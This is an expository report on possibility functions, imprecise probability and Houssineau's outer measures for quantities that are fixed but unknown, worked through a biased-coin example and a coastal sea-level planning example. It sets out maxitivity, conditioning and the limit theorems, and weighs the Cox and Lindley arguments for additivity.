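# Possibility functions and imprecise probability for quantities that are fixed but unknown

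## Random events, fixed unknowns and the demand that probabilities add up

Possibility functions and imprecise probability both express uncertainty in numbers without settling on a single probability distribution. They are meant mainly for a quantity that has a fixed but unknown value, such as the bias of a particular coin. A possibility function gives each candidate value a number between 0 and 1, according to how compatible that value is with the available information. Imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley put into its standard form in 1991, uses a set of probability distributions and works with the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. In both theories, the numbers for exclusive events need not add up as ordinary probabilities must, which accounts for much of what is attractive and awkward about them.

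This report returns to two examples. In the first, a coin has come up heads seven times in ten tosses, and someone wants to know its bias, or chance of heads on any one toss. In the second, a coastal planner has to prepare for a rise in sea level that may be low, middle or high, and experts disagree about how ice sheets behave.

### Random or merely unknown

In *Parameter estimation with a class of outer probability measures* (2018), the statistician Jeremie Houssineau uses a box of dice, each biased differently, to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. An operator picks any die he likes and throws it. The throw is random because the chosen die has a definite probability of showing a six, which a long run of throws would reveal. No stated law governs the operator's choice, so Houssineau treats it as a fixed fact that the onlooker does not know. He represents the two kinds of uncertainty with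 separate sets. One contains the random outcomes and carries a probability measure. The other contains the possible states of the fixed facts, one of which is the true state, and carries no probability. The probabilities on the first set may depend on which state is true.

Suppose the box holds only two dice, one that shows a six half the time and another that shows a six one time in ten. An onlooker who didn't see which die the operator picked knows that the probability of a six is either 0.5 or 0.1. To give a probability in between, such as 0.3, the onlooker would have to assume something about how often the operator picks each die, which the set-up doesn't specify.

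Many writers call uncertainty about random events aleatory and uncertainty about fixed unknowns epistemic. Houssineau calls the second kind deterministic uncertainty, which has the advantage of describing the fixed quantity rather than the person who is unsure of it. *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories* (Dubois, 2019) makes much the same distinction, between the variability of natural phenomena and a lack of information.

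The modeller chooses what to treat as random. Houssineau concedes that one could call the pick random, or the throw deterministic, or both. His working rule, which is close to that of frequentist statistics, is to model an experiment as random if repeating it would yield its outcomes with stable frequencies, and as deterministic but uncertain if nobody can easily repeat it or its outcomes show no regularity. The same quantity can therefore be classified differently as circumstances change. The bias of our coin is a fixed unknown, but if the coin came from a mint that had measured the biases of a million others, its bias would look much like a random draw. Sea-level rise over a century is hard to classify. The weather that contributes to it is clearly random, but there is only one planet and one such century, so a planner may reasonably treat the outcome as fixed but unknown.

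### What the axioms ask of an ignorant person

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published the usual axioms of probability in 1933. Take a set Ω of all the ways things might be, and call certain subsets of it events. A probability P gives each event a number such that:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A;
2. P(Ω) = 1;
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B exclude each other.

The first two axioms are largely conventions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). The third is additivity, which Kolmogorov extended to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events, though not everyone accepts this extension. Since A and not-A are mutually exclusive and together make up Ω, the axioms imply that P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

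Relative frequencies add up automatically, since if seven tosses in ten landed heads, three did not. When probability describes ignorance, additivity is a real constraint, and Houssineau, Chada and Delande (2019), in *Elements of Asymptotic Theory with Outer Probability Measures*, single it out as the most stringent assumption made in describing a fixed unknown by a probability. Someone who knows nothing about whether a parameter lies in a set A has no evidence against A or its complement, and so might want to give both the value 1. They also have no evidence for either, and so might want to give both a low value. Additivity rules out both choices because the two probabilities must sum to 1. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) makes the same objection in terms of mass, noting that a probability distribution must allocate a total mass of 1 however little anyone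 knows about where it should go.

If the planner tries to be fair by giving low, middle and high a probability of 1/3 each, "not high" gets 2/3, which is already an opinion about whether the sea will stay below the top band. If the existing sea wall holds unless the rise is high, the planner might just as naturally have started with two cases, wall holds and wall fails, and given each 1/2. The probability theorist Terrence Fine pointed out in 1973 that a person ignorant about some alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the probabilities that equal shares produce depend on how the alternatives are divided.

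### Wine and water

John Maynard Keynes named the rule of equal shares the principle of indifference, though he had reservations about the rule. It works well when there are few cases and only one obvious way to divide them. If a prize is behind one of three doors, for example, a probability of 1/3 for each door is hard to dispute, but the rule fails when the unknown is a continuous quantity.

A jug contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. To find the probability that this ratio is at most 2, we could spread probability evenly over its range. The whole range has length 3 − 1/3 = 8/3 and the part up to 2 has length 5/3, so the probability is 5/8, or 0.625. But we could equally use the ratio of water to wine, which also lies between 1/3 and 3. The ratio of wine to water is at most 2 exactly when the ratio of water to wine is at least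 1/2, and an even spread over the second ratio gives this a probability of (3 − 1/2) ÷ (8/3) = 15/16, or 0.9375, while other ways of describing the mixture give other answers.

| Quantity with an even spread | Its range | The event in those terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine to water | 1/3 to 3 | at most 2 | 0.625 |
| Water to wine | 1/3 to 3 | at least 1/2 | 0.9375 |
| Share of wine in the mixture | 1/4 to 3/4 | at most 2/3 | 0.833 |
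| Logarithm of wine to water | −log 3 to log 3 | at most log 2 | 0.816 |

The physicist E. T. Jaynes hoped to rescue the principle with an invariance condition, which requires two problems in which we have the same knowledge to get the same probabilities. Exchanging the words "wine" and "water" leaves the problem unchanged, but an even spread over the wine-to-water ratio implies a probability of 3/4 that there is more wine than water, which is absurd for someone who knows nothing to favour either. The condition therefore rules out the first two rows. The last two both satisfy it but still disagree, so we need a further reason to prefer one scale to the other. New proposals continue to appear. *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* (Parker and Jeynes, 2023) looks for the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

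Scientists don't always know which scale is the natural one, so this problem arises in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example from climate science: the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls are inversely related, and describe essentially the same element of the system. If a modeller expresses ignorance with a flat distribution over one, the implied distribution over the other is not flat. In 2014 the philosopher Jake Chandler made this a general argument. He argued that suspending judgement about a bounded quantity X should mean treating equal intervals of X alike, and that it should also mean suspending judgement about 1/X. No single probability distribution can meet both requirements, but the set of all distributions can.

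### One distribution for everything

A subjective Bayesian can accept every number in that table. On this view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and no one is obliged to spread belief evenly. The paradox refutes the principle of indifference, but it doesn't refute someone who says that 0.8 seems about right overall. The method is the same whether the uncertain quantity is random or fixed. According to Houssineau and colleagues, Bayesians model a fixed quantity as a random variable because they are unsure of it.

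Describing the coin's bias θ with a probability distribution p(θ) is convenient because the probability of heads on the next toss is then the average of θ under p, a single number that combines uncertainty about the bias with the randomness of the toss. If p is uniform before any tosses, the probability of heads after s heads in n tosses is (s + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that generalises a rule of Laplace's. Seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or about 0.67. There is also an argument that beliefs about θ must obey the probability axioms. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that if a person's betting odds violate the axioms, someone else can construct a set of bets on which that person loses whatever happens. The argument assumes that a person has a single price at which they would take either side of a bet, an assumption Walley dropped.

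Critics answer that a single probability cannot show how much evidence supports it. A coin that has landed heads about half the time over hundreds of tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed both get 0.5 for heads. Bayesians reply that the difference appears as soon as new evidence arrives. Under the formula above, one head in one toss gives a probability of 2/3, and so do seven heads in ten tosses. Another head raises the one-toss probability to 3/4 but the ten-toss probability only to 9/13, about 0.69. A tail instead lowers them to 1/2 and about 0.62. The distribution over θ therefore reflects the amount of evidence, even though the probability of heads does not. This seems a good reply as far as learning goes.

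[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "As far as learning goes, this is a good reply."]

It does less to justify choices. Many people would rather bet on the well-tested coin than on the untossed one, but someone who maximises expected value under a single distribution has no reason for that preference. A Bayesian may call the preference a mistake. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of one way of using possibility in statistics, instead rejects the belief that a single probability can capture both kinds of uncertainty.

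It is harder to say how useful one person's distribution is to somebody else. Suppose a second observer of the coin starts with an opinion equivalent to having already seen nine heads and nine tails. After seven heads in ten tosses, this observer gives the next toss a 17/30 probability of heads, about 0.57, compared with 0.67 for the first observer. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, their probabilities are 0.696 and 0.700, so their different starting opinions hardly matter. The planner cannot wait a thousand centuries for data, so the planner's answer will still depend on the starting opinion.

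### Lower and upper probabilities

The alternatives all give an event two numbers. The lower probability of A measures how far the evidence supports A, and the upper probability measures how far the evidence leaves A possible. The upper probability of A is one minus the lower probability of not-A, so the lower probabilities of all events determine the upper ones, and vice versa. For a set of distributions, the two numbers are the smallest and largest probabilities that its members give to A. For the onlooker with the two dice, a six has lower probability 0.1 and upper probability 0.5.

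Lower and upper probabilities are not additive in the urn example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. The urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Red has lower and upper probability 1/3. Blue and yellow each have lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3. "Blue or yellow" has probability exactly 2/3, although the two upper probabilities sum to 4/3 and the two lower ones to 0. Every possible composition of the urn still gives probabilities that obey Kolmogorov's axioms.

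Complete ignorance now has its own representation, in which any event that is neither certain nor impossible has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. The event that the wine-to-water ratio is at most 2, for example, has these bounds on every scale in the table. Possibility theory represents complete ignorance by the function that assigns 1 to every value. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026) point out in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* that probability has no direct analogue of this function.

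The gap between the bounds can be wide because evidence is missing or because it conflicts. If two equally reliable witnesses report opposite biases in a coin, the gap may be wide even though there is plenty of testimony. For a single probability the gap is always zero, so treating the gap as a measure of missing evidence would imply that evidence never leaves anything open.

### Deep uncertainty

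In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where we can calculate the probabilities or estimate them from frequencies, and "uncertainty" for cases where we have no such basis. Later writers on decisions often call the second case ambiguity. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red is risky and a bet on blue is ambiguous.

Deep uncertainty is a state in which the people concerned do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model. It includes Knight's uncertainty and also covers disagreement, where each of the planner's experts may hold a precise distribution but the group has no agreed one. Averaging the experts' distributions can introduce a dependence that none of them believes in. Suppose one expert gives each of two events probability 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both consider the events independent. The averaged distribution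 gives each event probability 1/2, but it gives the two together 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires.

The distinction between risk and deep uncertainty is also different from the distinction between random and fixed quantities. The bias of a coin from the well-documented mint is fixed but is only a risk in Knight's sense, while a random process can be deeply uncertain if nobody knows its law.

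### Lines of descent

People have long doubted that every uncertainty can be given a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* begins with Keynes, who held in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value. From the 1940s the economist G. L. S. Shackle described expectations by degrees of potential surprise, which are in effect degrees of impossibility. Derbyshire (2026) revives his theory for risk analysis, where an analyst can use only the knowledge available at the time. Arthur Dempster in 1967 and Glenn Shafer in 1976 developed belief functions, which put weight on sets of values as well as on single ones. Lotfi Zadeh founded possibility theory under that name in 1978 to represent the information in loose everyday words, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed it further. Walley's 1991 book grew out of de Finetti's work on betting,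 and *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) treats belief functions and possibility measures as special kinds of lower or upper probability. From about 2015 Houssineau arrived at possibility functions through outer measures, which Constantin Carathéodory had introduced a century earlier and mathematicians had used mostly to construct ordinary measures. Houssineau's interpretation of uncertainty closely follows Walley's, but Houssineau's aims are more practical.

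## Possibility functions and the loss of additivity

A possibility function f assigns each candidate value θ of an unknown quantity a number f(θ) between 0 and 1. A value with possibility 0 cannot be the true one. A value with possibility 1 agrees with all the available information, but that alone is no reason to believe it is the true one. The only formal requirement is that the supremum of f (its largest value, or its least upper bound if it has no largest value) is 1, so dividing any bounded positive function by its supremum gives a possibility function.

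Every event A then has two numbers, a possibility Π(A) and a necessity N(A):

Π(A) = sup { f(θ) : θ in A }

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

An event is as possible as its most possible member, and it is necessary to the extent that everything outside it has a low possibility. Suppose the coastal planner gives a low rise in sea level possibility 1, a middle rise 0.7 and a high rise 0.2. The two formulas give:

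| Event | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| low | 1 | 0.3 |
| middle | 0.7 | 0 |
| high | 0.2 | 0 |
| low or middle | 1 | 0.8 |
| low or high | 1 | 0.3 |
| middle or high | 0.7 | 0 |
| low, middle or high | 1 | 1 |

The possibilities of the three single values sum to 1.9 rather than 1. "Middle or high" has possibility 0.7, where additivity would require 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Possibility is therefore subadditive, meaning that the possibility of a union is at most the sum of the possibilities of its parts. The exact rule, maxitivity, is Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)), and it holds for any two rows of the table, whether or not the events overlap. The necessity of a union, by contrast, can exceed the sum of the necessities of its parts, since "low" has 0.3 and "middle" has 0 but "low or middle" has 0.8. The rule for necessity is N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B)). For example, "low" is the intersection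 of "low or middle" and "low or high", and its necessity of 0.3 is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.3.

There is no such rule for the possibility of a conjunction. "Low or high" has possibility 1 and "middle or high" has 0.7, but their conjunction, "high", has possibility 0.2, not the minimum of the two. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013) makes this point in reply to Peter Cheeseman, a defender of probability who had criticised possibility theory for a minimum rule that it doesn't contain.

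Because the supremum of f is 1, either A or its complement must have possibility 1. Any event with positive necessity then has possibility 1, so the interval from N(A) to Π(A) always has 0 or 1 as an endpoint. A possibility function therefore cannot represent the opinion that an event's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Where the numbers come from

Dubois says in *Uncertainty Theories* that anyone who uses numerical possibilities should explain where they come from. They can come from nested confidence statements. Suppose an expert is at least 0.3 sure that the rise will be low and at least 0.8 sure that it will be low or middle. The possibility of each value is 1 minus the highest confidence in any statement that excludes it. Neither statement excludes a low rise, so its possibility is 1. Only the first excludes a middle rise, so its possibility is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Both exclude a high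 rise, so its possibility is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The same function can be written as weights on sets of values. Dubois and Prade find the weights by taking differences between successive possibilities. "Low" alone gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, "low or middle" gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is not divided between the two values, and the set of all three values gets the remaining 0.2. These weights sum to 1. The possibility of an event is the total weight of the sets that overlap it. "Middle" overlaps the last two sets, so its possibility is 0.7, and "high" overlaps only the last, so its possibility is 0.2. "Middle or high" overlaps the same two sets as "middle", so its possibility is also 0.7. Adding 0.7 and 0.2 would count the last set twice.

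### Why the supremum

The probability of a set is the sum or integral of a distribution over it. Houssineau and colleagues look for an operation to replace the sum or integral so that a set, its complement and their union can all have the value 1. The supremum is one such operation.

Another rule would be to add the values and cap the total at 1, which would give "middle or high" a possibility of 0.9. But suppose the planner splits "high" into ten narrower bands and sees no reason to give any of them less than 0.2. The capped sum then gives "high" a possibility of 1, although the planner has learned nothing, while the supremum leaves it at 0.2. For a continuous quantity such as the coin's bias, the capped sum would be 1 on any interval where f stays above some positive number, however small.

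Houssineau also gives an intuitive reason for using a supremum instead of a sum. Exactly one state of the fixed facts is the true one, and a supremum likewise picks out a single point, the one where f is largest. A sum combines the contributions of many values, which makes sense when different outcomes occur over a long series of throws, but a fixed quantity has only one value.

### The calculus

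Possibility functions behave much like probability mass functions with a maximum in place of the sum, as *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) puts it. Suppose the planner considers the sea-level rise together with the state of a large ice sheet, and gives the six combinations these possibilities:

| | low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice sheet stable | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
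| ice sheet unstable | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

To recover the possibility function of the rise alone, the planner takes the largest number in each column, which gives 1, 0.7 and 0.2 again. The largest number in each row gives "stable" possibility 1 and "unstable" 0.7. Conditioning is division, as in probability:

f(rise | ice) = f(rise, ice) ÷ f(ice)

If the planner finds out that the ice sheet is unstable, they divide the bottom row by 0.7, which gives possibilities of about 0.14 for low, 1 for middle and 0.29 for high. For continuous quantities, this is simpler than conditioning a probability distribution, which requires densities because an exact value usually has probability zero. A possibility function has a meaningful value at every point, so the division works whenever the condition has a possibility above 0.

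Division is only one way to condition. Dubois notes that all versions of possibility theory accept maxitivity but differ on conditioning. An ordinal version, which uses only the ranking of the values, raises the highest remaining value to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the planner would end up with 0.1, 1 and 0.2.

Two quantities θ and ψ have independent descriptions if their joint possibility function is a product, f(θ, ψ) = f(θ) f(ψ). Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif stress that this is a property of the possibility functions, not of the quantities. A clerk with separate records from two tide gauges, who doesn't know that the gauges are in the same bay, may describe the two water levels by a product even though the levels rise and fall together. The biases of two coins from different mints are unrelated, but if a single witness of doubtful honesty reports on both, the description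 shouldn't be a product. Houssineau defines a stronger independence for the quantities themselves, which holds if θ can still take all of its values when ψ is fixed at any value. A subjective Bayesian could say much the same about degrees of belief, so the difference from probability is smaller here than it may seem.

### Changing the scale

If ψ = ζ(θ) for some function ζ, each value of ψ takes the possibility of the most possible θ that leads to it:

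f(ψ) = sup { f(θ) : ζ(θ) = ψ }

When ζ is one-to-one, each transformed value has the same possibility as the original value. A probability density needs a further factor, the Jacobian, to correct for how much ζ stretches or squeezes the scale, because a density is an amount of probability per unit of length. Possibilities need no such correction because they aren't amounts per unit of anything.

The coin example shows the effect of the Jacobian. For seven heads and three tails, a suitable possibility function for the coin's bias θ is θ⁷(1 − θ)³ divided by its maximum, which occurs at θ = 0.7. If we describe the coin by its odds θ/(1 − θ), the possibility function peaks at odds of 7/3, which correspond to the same bias. A probability density proportional to the same expression also peaks at a bias of 0.7, but when we convert it to odds, it peaks at 1.4, which corresponds to a bias of about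 0.58.

Total ignorance, f = 1, stays f = 1 under every change of variable, because a supremum of ones is always 1. This is why the event in the wine-and-water puzzle has the same two numbers on all four scales. Ignorance is also unchanged by regrouping. If the planner starts with f = 1 on three bands and merges them into "wall holds" and "wall fails", both cases get 1. In *What should we update?*, Houssineau (2026) lists both properties among his reasons for proposing f = 1 as a starting point for "objective" Bayesian inference.

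The puzzle was to find the probability that the ratio is at most 2, and this answer doesn't give one. It also still depends on knowing or assuming that the ratio lies between 1/3 and 3.

### Expected value, variance and two limit theorems

Houssineau and colleagues define the expected value E\*(θ) as the argmax of f, the value or set of values where f is largest. For the planner, this is a low rise, and it would still be a low rise if the middle one had possibility 0.99. This expected value commutes with every function, so E\*(T(θ)) = T(E\*(θ)), whereas the ordinary mean of a square generally differs from the square of the mean. If a low rise does no damage and a high one destroys the town, the expected damage is zero, because "expected value" here means the best-supported value. That makes it unsuitable for weighing how bad the possible outcomes are.

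The variance comes from the curvature of f at its peak μ:

V\*(θ) = −1 / f″(μ)

For the normal possibility function exp(−(θ − μ)²/2σ²), this gives σ², as expected. For the coin function, it gives 7 × 3 ÷ 10³ = 0.021, or a standard deviation of about 0.14. The variance can be misleading because it depends only on the shape of f near its peak. For example, exp(−|θ|/1000) has a sharp corner at 0, so its variance is zero by convention, even though θ = 100 still has a possibility of 0.90.

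These definitions come from two limit theorems, of which Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory*, published a later version. Imagine n tide gauges, each with a fixed but unknown error. The same possibility function f describes every error, and the descriptions are independent. An average error of x is as possible as the most possible combination of individual errors that produces it:

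fₙ(x) = sup { f(x₁) × … × f(xₙ) : (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n = x }

The law of large numbers requires f to be continuous, to fall to zero far from the origin, and to be twice continuously differentiable near every point where it is largest. As n grows, fₙ(x) tends to 1 if x lies in the convex hull of the argmax, and to 0 otherwise. On a line, this hull is the interval from the smallest point of the argmax to the largest. An average outside the interval requires either many errors at points where f is below 1, each of which shrinks the product, or a few enormous errors, whose possibility is close to zero. If f has a single peak, only an average at that peak remains fully possible in the limit. If f equals 1 at both −1 and +1, every average in between also remains fully possible, because nothing fixes the proportion of gauges that err each way.

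The central limit theorem concerns the sum of the deviations from μ divided by √n. It requires f to be twice differentiable and strictly log-concave, so log f curves downwards everywhere and f has only one peak. Log-concavity makes an equal split the most possible way to reach a given total, so a value t of the scaled sum has possibility f(μ + t/√n)ⁿ. For large n, the logarithm of f(μ + t/√n) is about f″(μ)t²/2n. Multiplying by n gives f″(μ)t²/2, so the limit is a normal possibility function with variance −1/f″(μ). If f″(μ) is zero, the limit is 1 everywhere. For example, if f(x) = exp(−x⁴), the possibility of t is exp(−t⁴/n), which tends to 1 for every t.

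These two theorems describe what information about many separate unknowns implies about their average. Neither is about frequencies, unlike the ordinary law of large numbers, which predicts them for a long run of tosses.

### Product or minimum

Suppose two reports on sea level both assign possibilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.2 to three values of the rise. Multiplying the possibilities for each value, and dividing by the supremum if it has dropped below 1, gives 1, 0.49 and 0.04. Taking the minimum for each value leaves them unchanged. The product is appropriate if the reports come from two research groups that used different evidence. If one group copied the other, the minimum is right and the product overstates the case against a high rise. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, who use the product, accept that users must therefore check their sources for overlap.

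*A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* (Aambø, 2026) shows that the minimum is the only rule for combining values on the scale from 0 to 1 under which repeating the same evidence changes nothing. The proof assumes that the combination x ∗ y never falls when x or y rises, that combining a value with 1 (no information) leaves it unchanged, and that x ∗ x = x. If x is at most y, then x = x ∗ x ≤ x ∗ y ≤ x ∗ 1 = x, so x ∗ y is x, the smaller of the two.

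A rule that gives no extra weight to repeated evidence also gives none to agreement between separate sources. If we describe the errors of the n gauges with a minimum instead of a product, and f has a single peak, the average of a thousand errors has exactly the same possibility function as one error. This is prudent if all the gauges came from one factory and may err in the same direction, but otherwise it discards most of the information in a thousand readings.

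Reports that partly overlap need a treatment between those for full overlap and no overlap. A possibility function raised to a positive power is still a possibility function, and Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif observe that f can be split into f^w and f^(1−w), whose product is f. If two copies of one report are each raised to the power 1/2 and then multiplied, the result is the original report. For reports that partly overlap, the choice of power is a matter of judgement.

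Conflicting reports are awkward to combine under both rules. If a second report gives 0.2, 0.7 and 1, the product is 0.2, 0.49 and 0.2, which rescales to 0.41, 1 and 0.41. The middle rise becomes fully possible although it was not the best candidate in either report. The supremum before rescaling, here 0.49, is a useful warning of conflict, which is lost if only the rescaled function is reported.

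### What goes with additivity

Houssineau lists one drawback of possibility functions: nobody can sample from them. Random draws require frequencies, which f does not contain. A planner with a probability distribution can simulate ten thousand futures and count how often the wall fails, but with a possibility function they must search for the most possible future in which it fails. This search is sometimes easier to compute, since it replaces an integral with an optimisation.

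Describing an event also now takes two numbers, because when A has possibility 1, the possibility of not-A can still be anything from 0 to 1. Dubois explains that one yes-or-no variable is not enough because it can encode only two of the three extreme states of mind: sure that A is true, sure that A is false, and ignorant.

Possibility functions replace the law of total probability, which averages over the ways an event can come about, with a maximum over those ways. In the ice-sheet table, a high rise has possibility 0.1 with a stable sheet and 0.2 with an unstable one, so its total possibility is 0.2. Raising the smaller value from 0.1 to 0.19 would leave the total unchanged.

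For the same reason, when many events each have a low possibility, the possibility that at least one occurs is also low. Suppose a sea wall has forty gates, each with an independent 0.05 probability of failing in a storm. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.87. If the 0.05 is instead a possibility, with independent descriptions, the possibility that at least one gate fails is still 0.05. Houssineau suggests reading the possibility of an event as the highest probability one would be willing to give it, and on that reading 0.05 is far too low for the whole wall. A fair lottery with a million tickets causes a similar problem. Every ticket is equally likely to win, so each gets possibility 1, and then "ticket 1 wins" and "some other ticket wins" both have possibility 1 and necessity 0.

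These failures arise because gates and lottery tickets are random, and a possibility function is the wrong tool for describing chance. When the planner cut "high" into ten bands, the total correctly stayed at 0.2, because the bands only described one fixed value more finely.

### Cox's theorem

Some defenders of probability go further and argue that no other measure of uncertainty is rational for fixed quantities either. The physicist R. T. Cox gave one such argument in 1946. He assumed that the plausibility of A given B is a real number, which we can write p(A | B), and he set two main conditions:

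1. The plausibility of "A and B" given C depends only on p(A | B and C) and p(B | C).
2. The plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A.

He also assumed that the functions expressing these two dependences are smooth. The first condition implies that the function combining two plausibilities is associative, because we can build up "A and B and C" in two orders and both must give the same result. If this function is smooth enough, it is ordinary multiplication on a suitably relabelled scale. The second condition then implies that, after one more relabelling, the plausibilities of A and not-A sum to 1. Any system that meets the conditions is therefore probability on a different scale.

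The proof needs more than these two conditions. *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011) constructs a measure of belief on a set of twelve points that meets both conditions with smooth functions, but no relabelling can turn it into a probability. A set this small has too few combinations of events to force the combining function to be associative everywhere. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern gives several sets of extra assumptions that repair the theorem and calls all of them "rather strong". Still, a gap that appears on small domains gives little support to possibility functions in particular.

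Dubois and Prade reply more directly. They find the first condition sensible, and possibility with conditioning by division satisfies it exactly. They reject the second because it assumes that one number describes the uncertainty of both A and not-A, which makes it impossible to distinguish between possible and certain. In the planner's table, "low or middle" and "low or high" both have possibility 1, but their complements have possibilities 0.2 and 0.7, so the possibility of a statement does not determine that of its complement. *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009) considers the objection that one number may be too few and defends using a single number to rank statements by how strongly one should believe them.

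For possibility functions the objection is weaker than it looks, because the average of an event's possibility and necessity determines both. Either the necessity is 0 or the possibility is 1, so an average below 0.5 means the necessity is 0, and an average above 0.5 means the possibility is 1. The averages of an event and its complement always sum to 1, so the average meets Cox's second condition. The planner's averages, for example, are 0.65 for low, 0.35 for middle, 0.1 for high and 0.35 for "middle or high". The average also meets the first condition, because the possibility and necessity of "A and B" follow from those of B and those of A given B.

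The average violates a further assumption that Dubois and Prade also identify. The combination must be strictly increasing, so that any gain in the plausibility of A given B makes "A and B" more plausible. "Middle or high" has an average of 0.35, and so does "middle". If the planner lowered the possibility of a high rise from 0.2 to 0.1, "middle" would become more plausible given "middle or high", but both averages would stay at 0.35. A defender of possibility functions therefore has to reject strictness, because objecting to the use of a single number isn't enough. That objection succeeds fully for Walley's theory, in which the lower and upper probabilities of an event can be any two numbers from 0 to 1 as long as the lower doesn't exceed the upper, because no continuous relabelling can represent two freely varying numbers as one.

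### Lindley's scores

In a 1982 argument by the statistician Dennis Lindley, a person states a number x for each event and receives a penalty that depends on x and on whether the event turns out to be true. The penalties for different events add up. A set of numbers is inadmissible if some other set would never give a larger total penalty and would sometimes give a smaller one.

If the penalty is the squared error and the planner states possibilities of 1 for "low" and 0.7 for "not low", the penalty is 0² + 0.7² = 0.49 when the sea-level rise is low and 1² + 0.3² = 1.09 otherwise. Stating 0.65 and 0.35 would reduce these penalties to about 0.25 and 0.85, so the possibilities give a larger penalty in both cases.

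Lindley allowed many other penalties. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out his assumptions, which are mainly that penalties add and vary smoothly with x, and that a single number is right for a certain truth and another for a certain falsehood. If s(x, 1) is the penalty when the event is true, s(x, 0) the penalty when it is false, and s′ the slope in x, the key formula is:

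P(x) = s′(x, 0) ÷ (s′(x, 0) − s′(x, 1))

P(x) is the probability at which x would be the best number to state. Lindley proved that if a person's numbers are admissible, the transformed values P(x) obey the probability axioms. For squared error, P(x) equals x. For other penalties, the stated numbers need not be probabilities but must be convertible into them, and Molinari stresses that this is a weaker conclusion than the usual one.

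Lindley concluded that possibility measures and belief functions are both inadmissible. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, found that some belief functions are admissible, but they confirmed his conclusion for possibility measures. They used a simple test, under which a measure is inadmissible if it gives two events the same value but gives their complements different values. The planner's measure does this with "low or middle" and "low or high".

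Goodman and colleagues offer two ways to soften the verdict, but neither helps much. They show that some possibility measures are limits of admissible ones, but their proofs cover only functions that stay below 1 everywhere or whose values sum to at most 1, and the planner's function meets neither condition. They also show that the theorem depends on adding the penalties. In their example, the total for three events is the product of the first two penalties plus the third, and the admissible numbers need not convert into probabilities. But that rule is a poor way to score answers, because a perfect answer about the first event cancels the penalty for any error about the second.

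The better reply is again that the game requires one number per event. A possibility of 1 for "low" is not a forecast that the rise will be low, so it scores badly when treated as one. Averaging possibility and necessity doesn't solve the problem this time, because the averages 0.65, 0.35 and 0.1 sum to 1.1. Under squared error, they score slightly worse than the same numbers with 1/30 subtracted from each. Someone who has to state single numbers should state probabilities, and a planner with a possibility function can do so by choosing a distribution within its bounds, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lindley's theorem doesn't show that this distribution was the planner's state of information all along. In *Scoring rules*, the philosopher John Norton argues more broadly that the premises of such proofs always contain a hidden assumption that probability is necessary.

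Lindley (1987) also made a practical argument in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, challenging his opponents to name anything their methods could do that probability couldn't do better. Only worked problems can settle that challenge, not a count of how many numbers are used to describe uncertainty about an event.

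## Outer measures that join a fixed unknown to chance

Many practical problems combine chance with a fixed unknown, and a possibility function is the wrong tool for the chance part, as the examples of the forty gates and the lottery tickets showed. Whether the planner's town floods in a given year late in the century depends on how far the sea has risen, which is fixed but unknown, and on that year's storms, which are random. Houssineau's outer measures combine both in one model by taking a supremum over the fixed part and an ordinary average over the random part.

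### The joint model

The model starts from the two sets in the box-of-dice example. Houssineau writes Ωᵤ for the set of fixed states, which has no probability measure, and Ωᵣ for the set of random outcomes, whose probability measure P(· | ωᵤ) may depend on the state ωᵤ. An uncertain variable is a function X(ωᵤ, ωᵣ) of a state and an outcome. The only requirement is that X be an ordinary random variable once we hold the state fixed.

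The state can change the probabilities, as when an operator picks one of several biased dice. It can also change the variable itself, as when the operator picks either a coin or a die, so that the throw gives heads or tails in one case and a number in the other. X is an ordinary random variable if neither it nor its probabilities depend on the state, and a fixed unknown if it doesn't depend on the random outcome. Houssineau and Bishop (2017), in *Smoothing and filtering with a class of outer measures*, point out that chance turns into fixed uncertainty as events happen. The result of a coin toss is random while the coin is in the air, but fixed and still unknown once the coin has landed under someone's hand.

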